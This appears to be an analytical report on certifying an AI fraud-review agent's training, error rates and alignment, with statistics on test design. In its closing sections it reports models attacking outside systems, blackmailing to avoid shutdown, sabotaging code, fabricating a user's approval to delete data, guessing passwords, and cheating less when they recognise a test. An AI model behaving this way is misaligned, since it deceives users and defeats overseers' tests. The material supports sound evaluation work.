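A certificate should not state a general rate at which Anthropic's models attack outside systems, because the rate depends on which runs are counted. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed would give a rate of about one in 23,500. The September figures, seven runs in 481 million, give about one in 69 million. The rate fell between July and September because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, not because the models had become three thousand times safer.

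A run in which the model could not reach the internet shows nothing about what it would have done with access. The incident rate should therefore be calculated only over runs in which the internet was actually open, and Anthropic's reports do not give that number. The first 141,006 were runs in which access was possible as far as the company knew, and that list turned out to have gaps. For illustration, if the connection had been open in 600 of them, six incidents would be a rate of 1%, and if it had been open in only 60, the rate would be 10%.

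Even the right denominator would have to be used carefully, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Those four runs are closer to one event than to four.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with a similar trap, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Every run offered the opportunity for such an action, so these figures have a clear denominator. But they describe an artificial situation that most users will never create, so they are no better as general rates. To report them honestly, a certificate would have to describe the situation next to the number.

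### Which statements rest on records

The bank's officer could support some statements about the version and conditions of use almost entirely from records. Others would depend on an assumption, which the certificate should state.

| Statement | Record that would support it | What the signatory still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| These model files produced the report | Matching hashes, signed by the hardware at the time | That the chip and its vendor's key are sound; for a hosted model without attestation, that the supplier is truthful |
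| The agent had these instructions, tools, permissions and settings | Dated copies and change logs | That the supplier added or changed nothing out of sight |
| The attached text is the agent's original output | The stored output and its hash from that night | That the logging software recorded it correctly |
| The safeguards were on | A log or attestation for that run | Nothing about whether they ran, but everything about whether they worked |
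| The test had no internet access | A connection check before the run and network logs during it | That the check covered every route out |
| The test conditions were similar to those of use | A comparison of the accounts, users and permissions in each | That the differences nobody measured do not matter |

Someone with Anthropic's records could have truthfully sworn that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but they would have needed to test the connection to swear that Claude actually had no access.

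## What can be certified about training

The bank's draft certificate states that the developer trained the agent's model on the data in Annex B, "which included no records of this customer". That sentence is about what the developer did. A certificate might also describe what the developer was aiming at, or how the model turned out, and these need different evidence:

- What the developer did covers the data sources, the date when collection stopped, the filtering, the stages of training and the amount of computing. Records made during the run can support these statements.
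- What the developer aimed at means the behaviour that training rewarded. The evidence is in documents, such as the scoring code and the guide for human reviewers.
- What resulted is the behaviour of the finished model, and only tests of that model can show it.

Suppose the guide told reviewers to mark down any report that left out an innocent explanation. The developer could prove this by producing the guide. But hurried reviewers may have kept rewarding clear stories, and the agent would still have learned to leave out the market stall. Careful reviewers may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how unbalanced data can teach a bad habit even though each example looks harmless. A signatory should therefore avoid writing that a model "was trained to be honest". Readers will probably think this describes the result,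 when the developer may have evidence only of the aim.

### Manifests, logs and checkpoints

Three kinds of record can support a statement about what the developer did. A data manifest lists every file, with its source, date and hash. A run log records the settings, the code version and the order in which the software loaded the data. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The manifest may list only what the developer meant to use, so somebody should compare it with the log.

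A signatory could use these records to support the claim that Annex B is complete. The claim that it contains no records of this customer is much harder to support, because it covers everything in every file. The customer's deposits might appear under a misspelt name, or in a leaked database that the developer copied from the web without noticing. A safer statement would be that, on a given date, the developer searched the listed files for the customer's name, address and account number and found no match.

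### Proving that the data produced the weights

A court might also doubt the records themselves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a given set of weights. The developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and the checker does three things:

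1. Confirm that the developer fixed the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise a dishonest developer could work backwards from the finished model, or simply declare that training had started there.
2. Test whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data that the developer supposedly used just before saving it. Models briefly do better on examples they have just seen.
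3. Repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

This can take as little as 1.3% of the original computing. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that it is provably secure, and they accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points. One customer's records would be only a few data points, and so would the data used for some kinds of sabotage, since an attacker can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) with very little data.

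Repeating the training exactly would be stronger evidence, but the rounding differences described in the previous section normally prevent it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed those differences in *OPEN-1B* by fixing the order of every calculation and making different kinds of chip round in the same way. Anyone can replay a step of their model's initial training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same weights. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps.

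The method made training about five times as expensive. With a limited budget, Donaghy and colleagues used roughly a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable open model, and their small model, with 1.6 billion parameters (learned numbers), scored worse on standard tests. No auditor could replay the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The assurance this gives will depend on how many steps people actually check.

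*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the records in a signed chain, and replays a random 1% of the updates. This slowed training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters. The certificate also lets a checker ask whether a particular piece of data was used, which is almost exactly the question about the bank's customer.

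In their tests, the software was nearly certain to detect tampering on the scale that earlier research had found necessary to corrupt a model. However, they spread the altered data evenly through training. If the checker replays 1% of updates, an undeclared record used in a single update has about a 1% chance of being discovered. It would have to affect about 300 updates for that chance to reach 95%. A developer who put all the undeclared data into a few updates could probably avoid detection unless the checker replayed far more of the run.

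The fast version also relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the program that signs the records. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would remove much of the need for this trust, but Liu and Sharma say they are usually too slow. One such method took just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

Exact replay may be more practical for fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which someone adapts an existing model to a task. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got identical results each time. Training took about 9% to 11% longer. Each run had only 300 steps, but a bank that paid a contractor to fine-tune a model on its old reports might reasonably ask for this kind of record.

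None of these methods would help much with a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Liu and Sharma's method requires access to at least the finished weights, and Choi and colleagues' method requires the data as well. Even a perfect proof shows only that certain files produced certain weights. If the manifest describes a file as "public forum posts" but the file contains stolen bank records, the proof will still succeed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls proof of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and recommends combining it with records of where each dataset came from.

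### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers list their main sources by type, including public datasets, licensed data, websites, users' data and text written by other models. Large developers also list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they took from them.

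The summary contains far less detail than a manifest. The bank's customer could learn that the developer had copied a particular news site, but not whether a particular article was in the data, let alone whether the model had seen the bank's test. The summary is still useful because the developer publishes it before anyone knows what a later trial will be about. A lawyer could compare it with the certificate and ask about any differences.

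### The 2024 draft on training data

The November meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) include a draft amendment to Rule 901(b)(9), the American evidence rule about systems that produce accurate results. A party that acknowledged that AI had generated an item would have had to describe the training data and the software, and show that they "produced reliable results in this instance". The draft would also have changed "accurate" to "reliable" in the rest of the rule.

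The drafters offered this only as an alternative to a new Rule 707, and the committee chose Rule 707 the following May. Furman explained that the unreliability of machine learning could be hidden in the program, which made the problem like that of unreliable expert testimony. By December the committee agreed with Imwinkelried and Capra that the wording about accuracy was misplaced. Furman reported that the committee considered Rule 901(b)(9) "an odd fit for an authenticity rule".

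The committee was probably right, because under Rule 901's low standard, a long list of datasets might have looked impressive without showing that the system worked. The phrase "in this instance" was also awkward, because nobody can check whether the agent was right about this customer without already knowing why the customer split the deposits. The prosecutor would still have had to rely on tests of similar cases.

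The 2024 draft would have required a description of the training data in every case it covered, but the latest version of Rule 707 mentions training data only in its note, as one of the things a judge would usually consider. A defendant who wants to know whether the developer trained the agent mainly on large companies' accounts would have to persuade the judge to ask.

### When the test was in the training data

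The training data also affects the error rate in the certificate. If the model saw the test questions or answers in training, which researchers call contamination, a good score may show only that it remembered them.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the best-known tests of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI prepared this version in 2024, with software engineers checking each problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

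One early sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning contained the answer, apparently from the project's published release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 attempts to elicit what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original correction or exact details for at least some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

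This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, although OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken, so a test can be flawed even if a model has never seen it.

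### Before swearing that a test was unseen

The bank's test should be safer, because it used private customer accounts. But before swearing that the model had never seen them, the signatory would need to check:

- whether the accounts, the correct answers or the material behind them had ever been public. Release notes gave away the "edit_only" setting, even though they were not part of the test
- whether the developer had searched the data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and any text written by other models. The search should cover reworded copies as well as exact ones
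- whether earlier trials had sent the accounts to the developer's servers, and whether the developer could keep them for training
- whether the finished model could recall any of the accounts when someone tried to make it do so. Success would prove contamination, but failure would be weak evidence that there was none
- whether anyone had used the test scores to choose between versions or improve the instructions. Repeated adjustment can fit an agent to a test that the model itself has never seen.

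Test authors can make the search easier with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that they put in every test file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it. The filter misses copies of the questions that lack the string, so OpenAI also recommends password-protecting published tests.

The bank could answer some of these questions itself, but only the developer could search the training data. A truthful certificate would say that the bank had never published the accounts and that the developer had reported, in an attached signed statement, finding no match.

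### Training errors that developers found later

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to correct what people believed about their training. The errors concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and to leave out anything incriminating. People who read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour could then miss it.

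Anthropic first disclosed that an error in training Claude Opus 4.6 had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. While assessing Mythos Preview, the company reported a different error that had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes both errors.

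If an Anthropic manager had sworn, after the first disclosure, that the grader had seen the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes, the statement would have been honest and precise, but the figure would have been too low by a factor of at least 800. The manager could have avoided making a false statement by swearing only that the company knew of one error and had measured its extent.

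Anthropic checked its training tasks for faults before using them. It found and fixed many, but it knew that the checks had missed some and had not measured how many. The company judged that the errors in its processes were not a significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had praised the company for apparently keeping to it. OpenAI later built an automated system to scan its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of them. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure of this finding. An OpenAI manager could have truthfully sworn that the company's policy was to keep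 the reasoning from graders, but not that no grader had seen it.

Redwood suggests that someone at Anthropic could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8% of the examples contained the reasoning, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But if an error affected only 0.01% of examples, someone reading 100 would miss it 99% of the time, and a developer would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Redwood also proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a training example and checks whether the score changes.

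A signatory could report such a check as follows: "Our policy is to hide the model's reasoning from graders. We examined 30,000 grader inputs, chosen at random from all of training, and none contained it." If the sample was random and the check could recognise the reasoning, the signatory could claim with 95% confidence that the grader saw it in no more than about 1 in 10,000 cases.

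## What can be certified about error rates

An error rate is the share of cases of a defined kind in which a system gives a wrong result. The bank's draft certificate puts the review agent's error rate at 3%, because the agent wrongly flagged 60 of 2,000 innocent customers. To use that figure, a reader must know what counted as an error, what counted as a case, how the bank chose the cases, and who decided which results were wrong.

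### What the figure counts

The bank could calculate the error rate per customer or per transaction. Suppose each customer in the test made 30 transactions, and the agent had a 0.1% chance of writing a false report about each transaction. If the errors were independent, the agent would write at least one false report about roughly 3% of customers (1 − 0.999³⁰). A signatory could therefore truthfully state the agent's error rate as 3% or 0.1%, and the lower figure would look much better in court.

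Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would want the rate per response, since they receive responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

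The agent can also make several kinds of error. It can report an innocent customer, miss a guilty one, or report a guilty one while leaving out evidence in the customer's favour. Each kind needs its own rate, because reducing one often increases another. For example, an agent that never wrote a report would accuse no innocent customers but would miss every guilty one.

The bank should draw test cases at random from the transactions that the agent will screen, because staff who choose them by hand may favour ones that are easy to classify. Investigators should then decide which transactions are innocent without seeing the agent's output, which could influence their judgement. The FBI sometimes hides one fingerprint examiner's answer from the next for the same reason.

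TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies products, has similar requirements for AI. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists three: a statistical definition of the area where the system will be used, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that area. The minimum is a useful addition, since Rule 901(b)(9) sets none. The bank should choose the minimum before the test, because otherwise it could call any result acceptable.

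### A test with no errors

Suppose the bank runs the agent on 3,000 innocent transactions, each from a different customer, and the agent writes no reports. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can then look for the highest p at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

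Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. An AI developer that found no exposed reasoning in 30,000 random grader inputs could use it to put the rate at no more than about 1 in 10,000.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use the same rule to meet regulatory requirements when a suspected side effect did not appear in trials. This sets a precedent for reporting an upper bound to a regulator instead of claiming that a product has no risk. However, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, a bank that checked only whether the agent had filed a report would not notice if the agent had frozen someone's account.

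The agent screens 100,000 transactions a day, so even with no errors in the 3,000 test cases, the bank could expect up to about 100 false reports a day. If the agent had made three errors, the 95% interval for its error rate would be about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 20 to 290 false reports a day.

The bank should avoid the most common formula for error bars, which relies on a normal approximation. If the test finds no errors, that formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few cases the bank tested.

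### Near-copies of the same case

Collecting 3,000 separate transactions is a lot of work. The bank might instead write 300 templates, such as "a shopkeeper deposits the week's takings", and make ten variants of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated cases.

The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 3,000 cases count as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

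Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate differ from template to template. Under the same assumptions, that model gives a bound of about 0.34%. If the variants of each template always succeeded or failed together, the bank would in effect have only 300 cases, and the bound would be 1%.

| Result of the test | Relation between the cases | Error rate (95%) | False reports a day |
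|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 3,000 | Independent | Up to 0.1% | Up to 100 |
| 3 errors in 3,000 | Independent | 0.02% to 0.29% | 20 to 290 |
| No errors in 3,000 | 300 templates, correlation 0.5, approximate adjustment | Up to 0.55% | Up to 550 |
| No errors in 3,000 | 300 templates, variants always agree | Up to 1% | Up to 1,000 |

If a test finds no errors, the bank can't estimate the correlation from it, because every template has the same result. The bank would have to take the correlation from another test or assume the worst case.

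*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions made standard errors in real evaluations up to three times larger. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that even these adjusted errors are unreliable in small tests. In its simulations of related questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. A signatory would therefore be wise to have a statistician choose the method before the test.

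### How many of the agent's flags are correct

Even a very low rate of false reports does not mean that most reports are correct. Suppose that one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that the agent detects 99% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent transactions. Of 100,000 transactions in a day:

- 10 are fraudulent, and the agent flags 9.9 of them on average
- 99,990 are innocent, and the agent flags about 100 of them.

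Only 9.9 of about 110 flags, or 9%, are correct.

A juror who heard that the agent wrongly flags one innocent transaction in 1,000 might mistakenly conclude that the defendant is 99.9% likely to be guilty. Jurors can make the same mistake with a DNA likelihood ratio. The flag is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of fraud by 990 (the 99% detection rate divided by the 0.1% false positive rate). But the odds were only about 1 to 10,000 before the flag, so they rise to about 1 to 10.

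The 9% also depends on how common fraud is. If one transaction in 1,000 were fraudulent, about half the flags would be correct. The bank does not know the true rate of fraud, because fraud that nobody discovers never enters its records. For the same reason, it can measure the 99% detection rate only on frauds that somebody has already caught, which were probably easier to detect than the rest.

A more direct approach would be to have investigators follow up a random sample of the agent's real reports. If they confirmed 18 of 200, the bank could certify that figure without guessing how common fraud is. The figure would still depend on the investigators' judgement, and some of the 200 reports would probably remain unresolved.

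### Failures too rare for ordinary testing

For some failures, a bound of 0.1% is far too high. Civil aviation has used a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical equipment. In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers calculated the testing needed to show that software met such a limit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

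Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. Some AI systems might qualify, because a developer can run thousands of tests in parallel. But testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. To show that the agent's false-report rate is below one in a million, the bank would need about three million clean cases. If an investigator took ten minutes to establish that each transaction was innocent, the work would take 500,000 hours.

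Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t without failing, then under the paper's assumptions the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t without failing. If we count cases instead of hours, an agent that had passed 3,000 cases would have about a 3% chance of handling the next day's 100,000 without an error.

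An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but such reasons are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose methods had succeeded all n times they were used. An observer who knows nothing else about the methods' success rate would put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight good products in a row would give only 90%, and this assumes the next product is similar to the earlier ones, which may not be true of a new AI model.

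Other engineers later cited the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit on what tests can prove. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) denies this. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. Cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but a longer test is useful only if the test software and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy.

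Kaur applies similar reasoning to AI safety tests, asking how well a test with no failures distinguishes a failure rate of p from a rate of p/2. A clean result on n independent cases is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. For a clean result to be one-tenth as likely at the higher rate, a tester needs 458 cases if p is 1%, but about 46,000 if p is 0.01%. Many public safety tests have a few hundred cases, so they can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

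A tester can do better by looking for failures. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, that one result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a 0.1% failure rate. But the tester must have measured the 90% rate on models known to be unsafe, and must count the whole attack as one trial, even if it used a hundred prompts.

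### Forecasting from smaller samples

Recent research tries to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may fail on a given query only occasionally. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually doesn't.
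2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to those ten and extend it to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

In one study, researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful response to any single query among 90,000. Of these misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

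The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. The bank could use 3,000 transactions to forecast the worst of 300,000, but the agent would screen that many in three days. A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is useful for deciding how closely to monitor the agent. In a certificate, it would mislead readers unless the signatory called it a forecast and stated how accurate the method has been.

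Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model fails on one particular query. They sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct mathematically for the alteration. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a bank using a model on a supplier's servers would have to ask the supplier to do it.

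Their results also show that trying each request only once may miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. A small Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sent each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sent each request 10,000 times.

### Consistency across repeated tries

More capable models are also inconsistent, even on easy questions. Google researchers measured this with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects, following simple instructions and reading charts. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. They asked 18 models every question six times.

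The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If each try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Running the bank's agent twice and comparing the reports would therefore catch some errors but miss others.

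Failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other versions. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. If the bank's templates behaved similarly, the approximate bound after a clean test would be between 0.18% and 0.28%, instead of the 0.55% from assuming a correlation of 0.5. But the bank would need evidence that failures on its transactions are as weakly correlated as failures on these questions.

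The percentages are also not error rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, although most of the 18 models came out later. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly. The models had the most trouble with pictures, but the bank's agent reads text. The nine best models were fully consistent 83% to 97% of the time on text-only families.

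The error rate of a system whose answers vary can still be stable over many runs, as long as the model, settings and conditions of use stay the same. Kamaria (2026), a consultant, emphasized the variation in *Suggestion Regarding Proposed Rule 707*, telling the American rules committee that accuracy "is not a fixed property" of such a system. The bank could run each case ten times and report both the average error rate and the share of cases with at least one error.

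### Errors by the grader

Developers increasingly use another AI model to decide whether each answer is right. The bank might do this to find out how often the agent's reports leave out an innocent explanation, since reading thousands of reports would be slow for people.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports leave something out. The AI grader flags 30 of these, along with 19 of the 950 good reports. That gives an error rate of 4.9%, close to the true rate of 5%, but only because the 20 faulty reports it missed and the 19 good ones it wrongly flagged nearly cancel out.

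The grader's errors stop cancelling out when the agent changes. If the bank improved the agent so that only 10 reports in 1,000 left something out, the same grader would notice 6 of them and wrongly object to about 20 good ones. The measured rate would fall only from 4.9% to 2.6%, while the true rate would fall from 5% to 1%.

The bank can correct for this if it knows how good the grader is. The true rate is approximately:

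(measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the first test this gives (4.9% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%) = 5%. To measure the grader's two rates, people have to check a random sample that includes both accepted and rejected reports. The certificate's interval should also allow for uncertainty in those rates. The correction becomes useless for very rare failures. If one output in 10,000 is a failure and the grader rejects one good output in 1,000, the grader will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

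Kelly and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade answers and a Claude model to check those marked wrong. The Claude model judged that about 3% of the answers it checked might have been acceptable. That is reassuring about answers wrongly marked as errors, but the check did not cover answers marked correct. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that a grader might favour models from its own developer.

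Human graders need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an education study in which 28 graders using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The bank should therefore have at least two investigators judge each case independently, and report how often they disagree.

### When the inputs change

An error rate can change even if the agent stays the same. Suppose, as before, that the agent wrongly flags half of the market traders, but only about 2% of other innocent customers. If the bank then opened branches near several markets, and traders grew from 2% of its customers to 10%, the overall error rate would rise from 3% to about 6.8%.

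The bank could predict this change because it knew the rate for each group. If the test had included no traders, it could not have made the prediction. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test cases to real ones, a test with no errors places no upper limit on the error rate in use. All the failures could involve a kind of case that is rare in the test and common in practice.

Publicly available safety tests differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The tests might still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended, but nobody has published enough real attacks to check.

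Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The bank should therefore test the agent on account histories exactly as its database supplies them, including abbreviations and missing entries, and report a separate error rate for each large group of customers.

### A sentence to sign and a sentence to refuse

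If the bank ran such a test and the agent made three errors, its officer could sign this sentence:

"On 2 February the bank ran the agent described in Annex A once on each of 3,000 personal-account transactions from January. The bank had drawn these at random, one per customer, from the transactions that two investigators had judged innocent without seeing the agent's output. The agent wrote a report on three of the 3,000 (0.1%; 95% interval 0.02% to 0.29%)."

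The officer should refuse to sign this one, even though it uses the same figure:

"There is only a 0.1% chance that the agent's report on this customer is wrong."

The test measured how often the agent reports innocent transactions, not how often its reports are wrong. If one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the agent catches 99% of fraud and reports 0.1% of innocent transactions, about 91% of its reports are wrong.

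## What can be certified about alignment

The alignment claim in the bank's draft certificate reads: "I believe that the agent does not leave out or distort evidence, even where doing so would earn its report a better rating." An error rate from ordinary accounts can't support the second half of that claim. Testers would have to create situations in which leaving something out would earn the report a better rating, and count how often the agent does it. They would also need some reason to think the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

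AI developers call this kind of work alignment evaluation. Anthropic describes its own evaluations in risk reports and in system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models.

### How developers test for misalignment

Some tests tempt a model to misbehave. In 2025, researchers reported that, in an invented scenario, models from several developers would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds case studies of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. A case study shows that a model can misbehave, but it doesn't measure how often the model will do so.

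An automated audit covers many more situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes one that works as follows:

1. Staff write short descriptions of about 2,100 scenarios, mostly by hand. These include attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave, and routine work.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It writes the instructions, plays the user, supplies tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions.
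3. A judge model scores each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, on a scale that goes up to 10.
4. Researchers compare the average scores with those of earlier models.

One of the scored behaviours is "important omissions", meaning failure to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. This is close to the bank's worry, and Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models. But the score doesn't measure how often omissions happen, and Anthropic warns that scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. An average can also hide a rare failure. If a clean session scores 1 and the worst possible session scores 10, a model that hid crucial evidence in one session out of a hundred, and behaved perfectly in the rest, would average 1.09.

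Anthropic also monitors how models behave when its own staff use them. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a task. The true rate may be higher, because an automated monitor flagged the cases and will have missed some. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation from the user. A bank should worry about an agent that can do this, even if it happens rarely.

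Finally, researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". These patterns can reveal what the model's written reasoning leaves out. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions for a user, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware the actions were transgressive.

The results of all these methods depend heavily on the situation. Anthropic used an automated classifier to count clear cases in which Mythos 5.1 used or looked for credentials it should not have had. The classifier flagged no cases in a fixed set of older training tasks, and 0.43% of episodes across all training tasks. But when researchers gave the model a login screen and no password, it tried to guess one every time. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing. A signatory could truthfully quote 0%, 0.43% or 100%, and each figure would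 mislead a reader who didn't know which situation it came from.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high for internal signs of this awareness, meaning that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

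A reader can't tell from these figures how to correct the audit's results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little information about the direction or size of the effect. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it assumes that nothing in the test is real, as some of Anthropic's models apparently did in the cybersecurity incidents.

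In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which came from a few days' work on a single artificial task, very tentative. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and a tester who had included that line in every prompt would have measured only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

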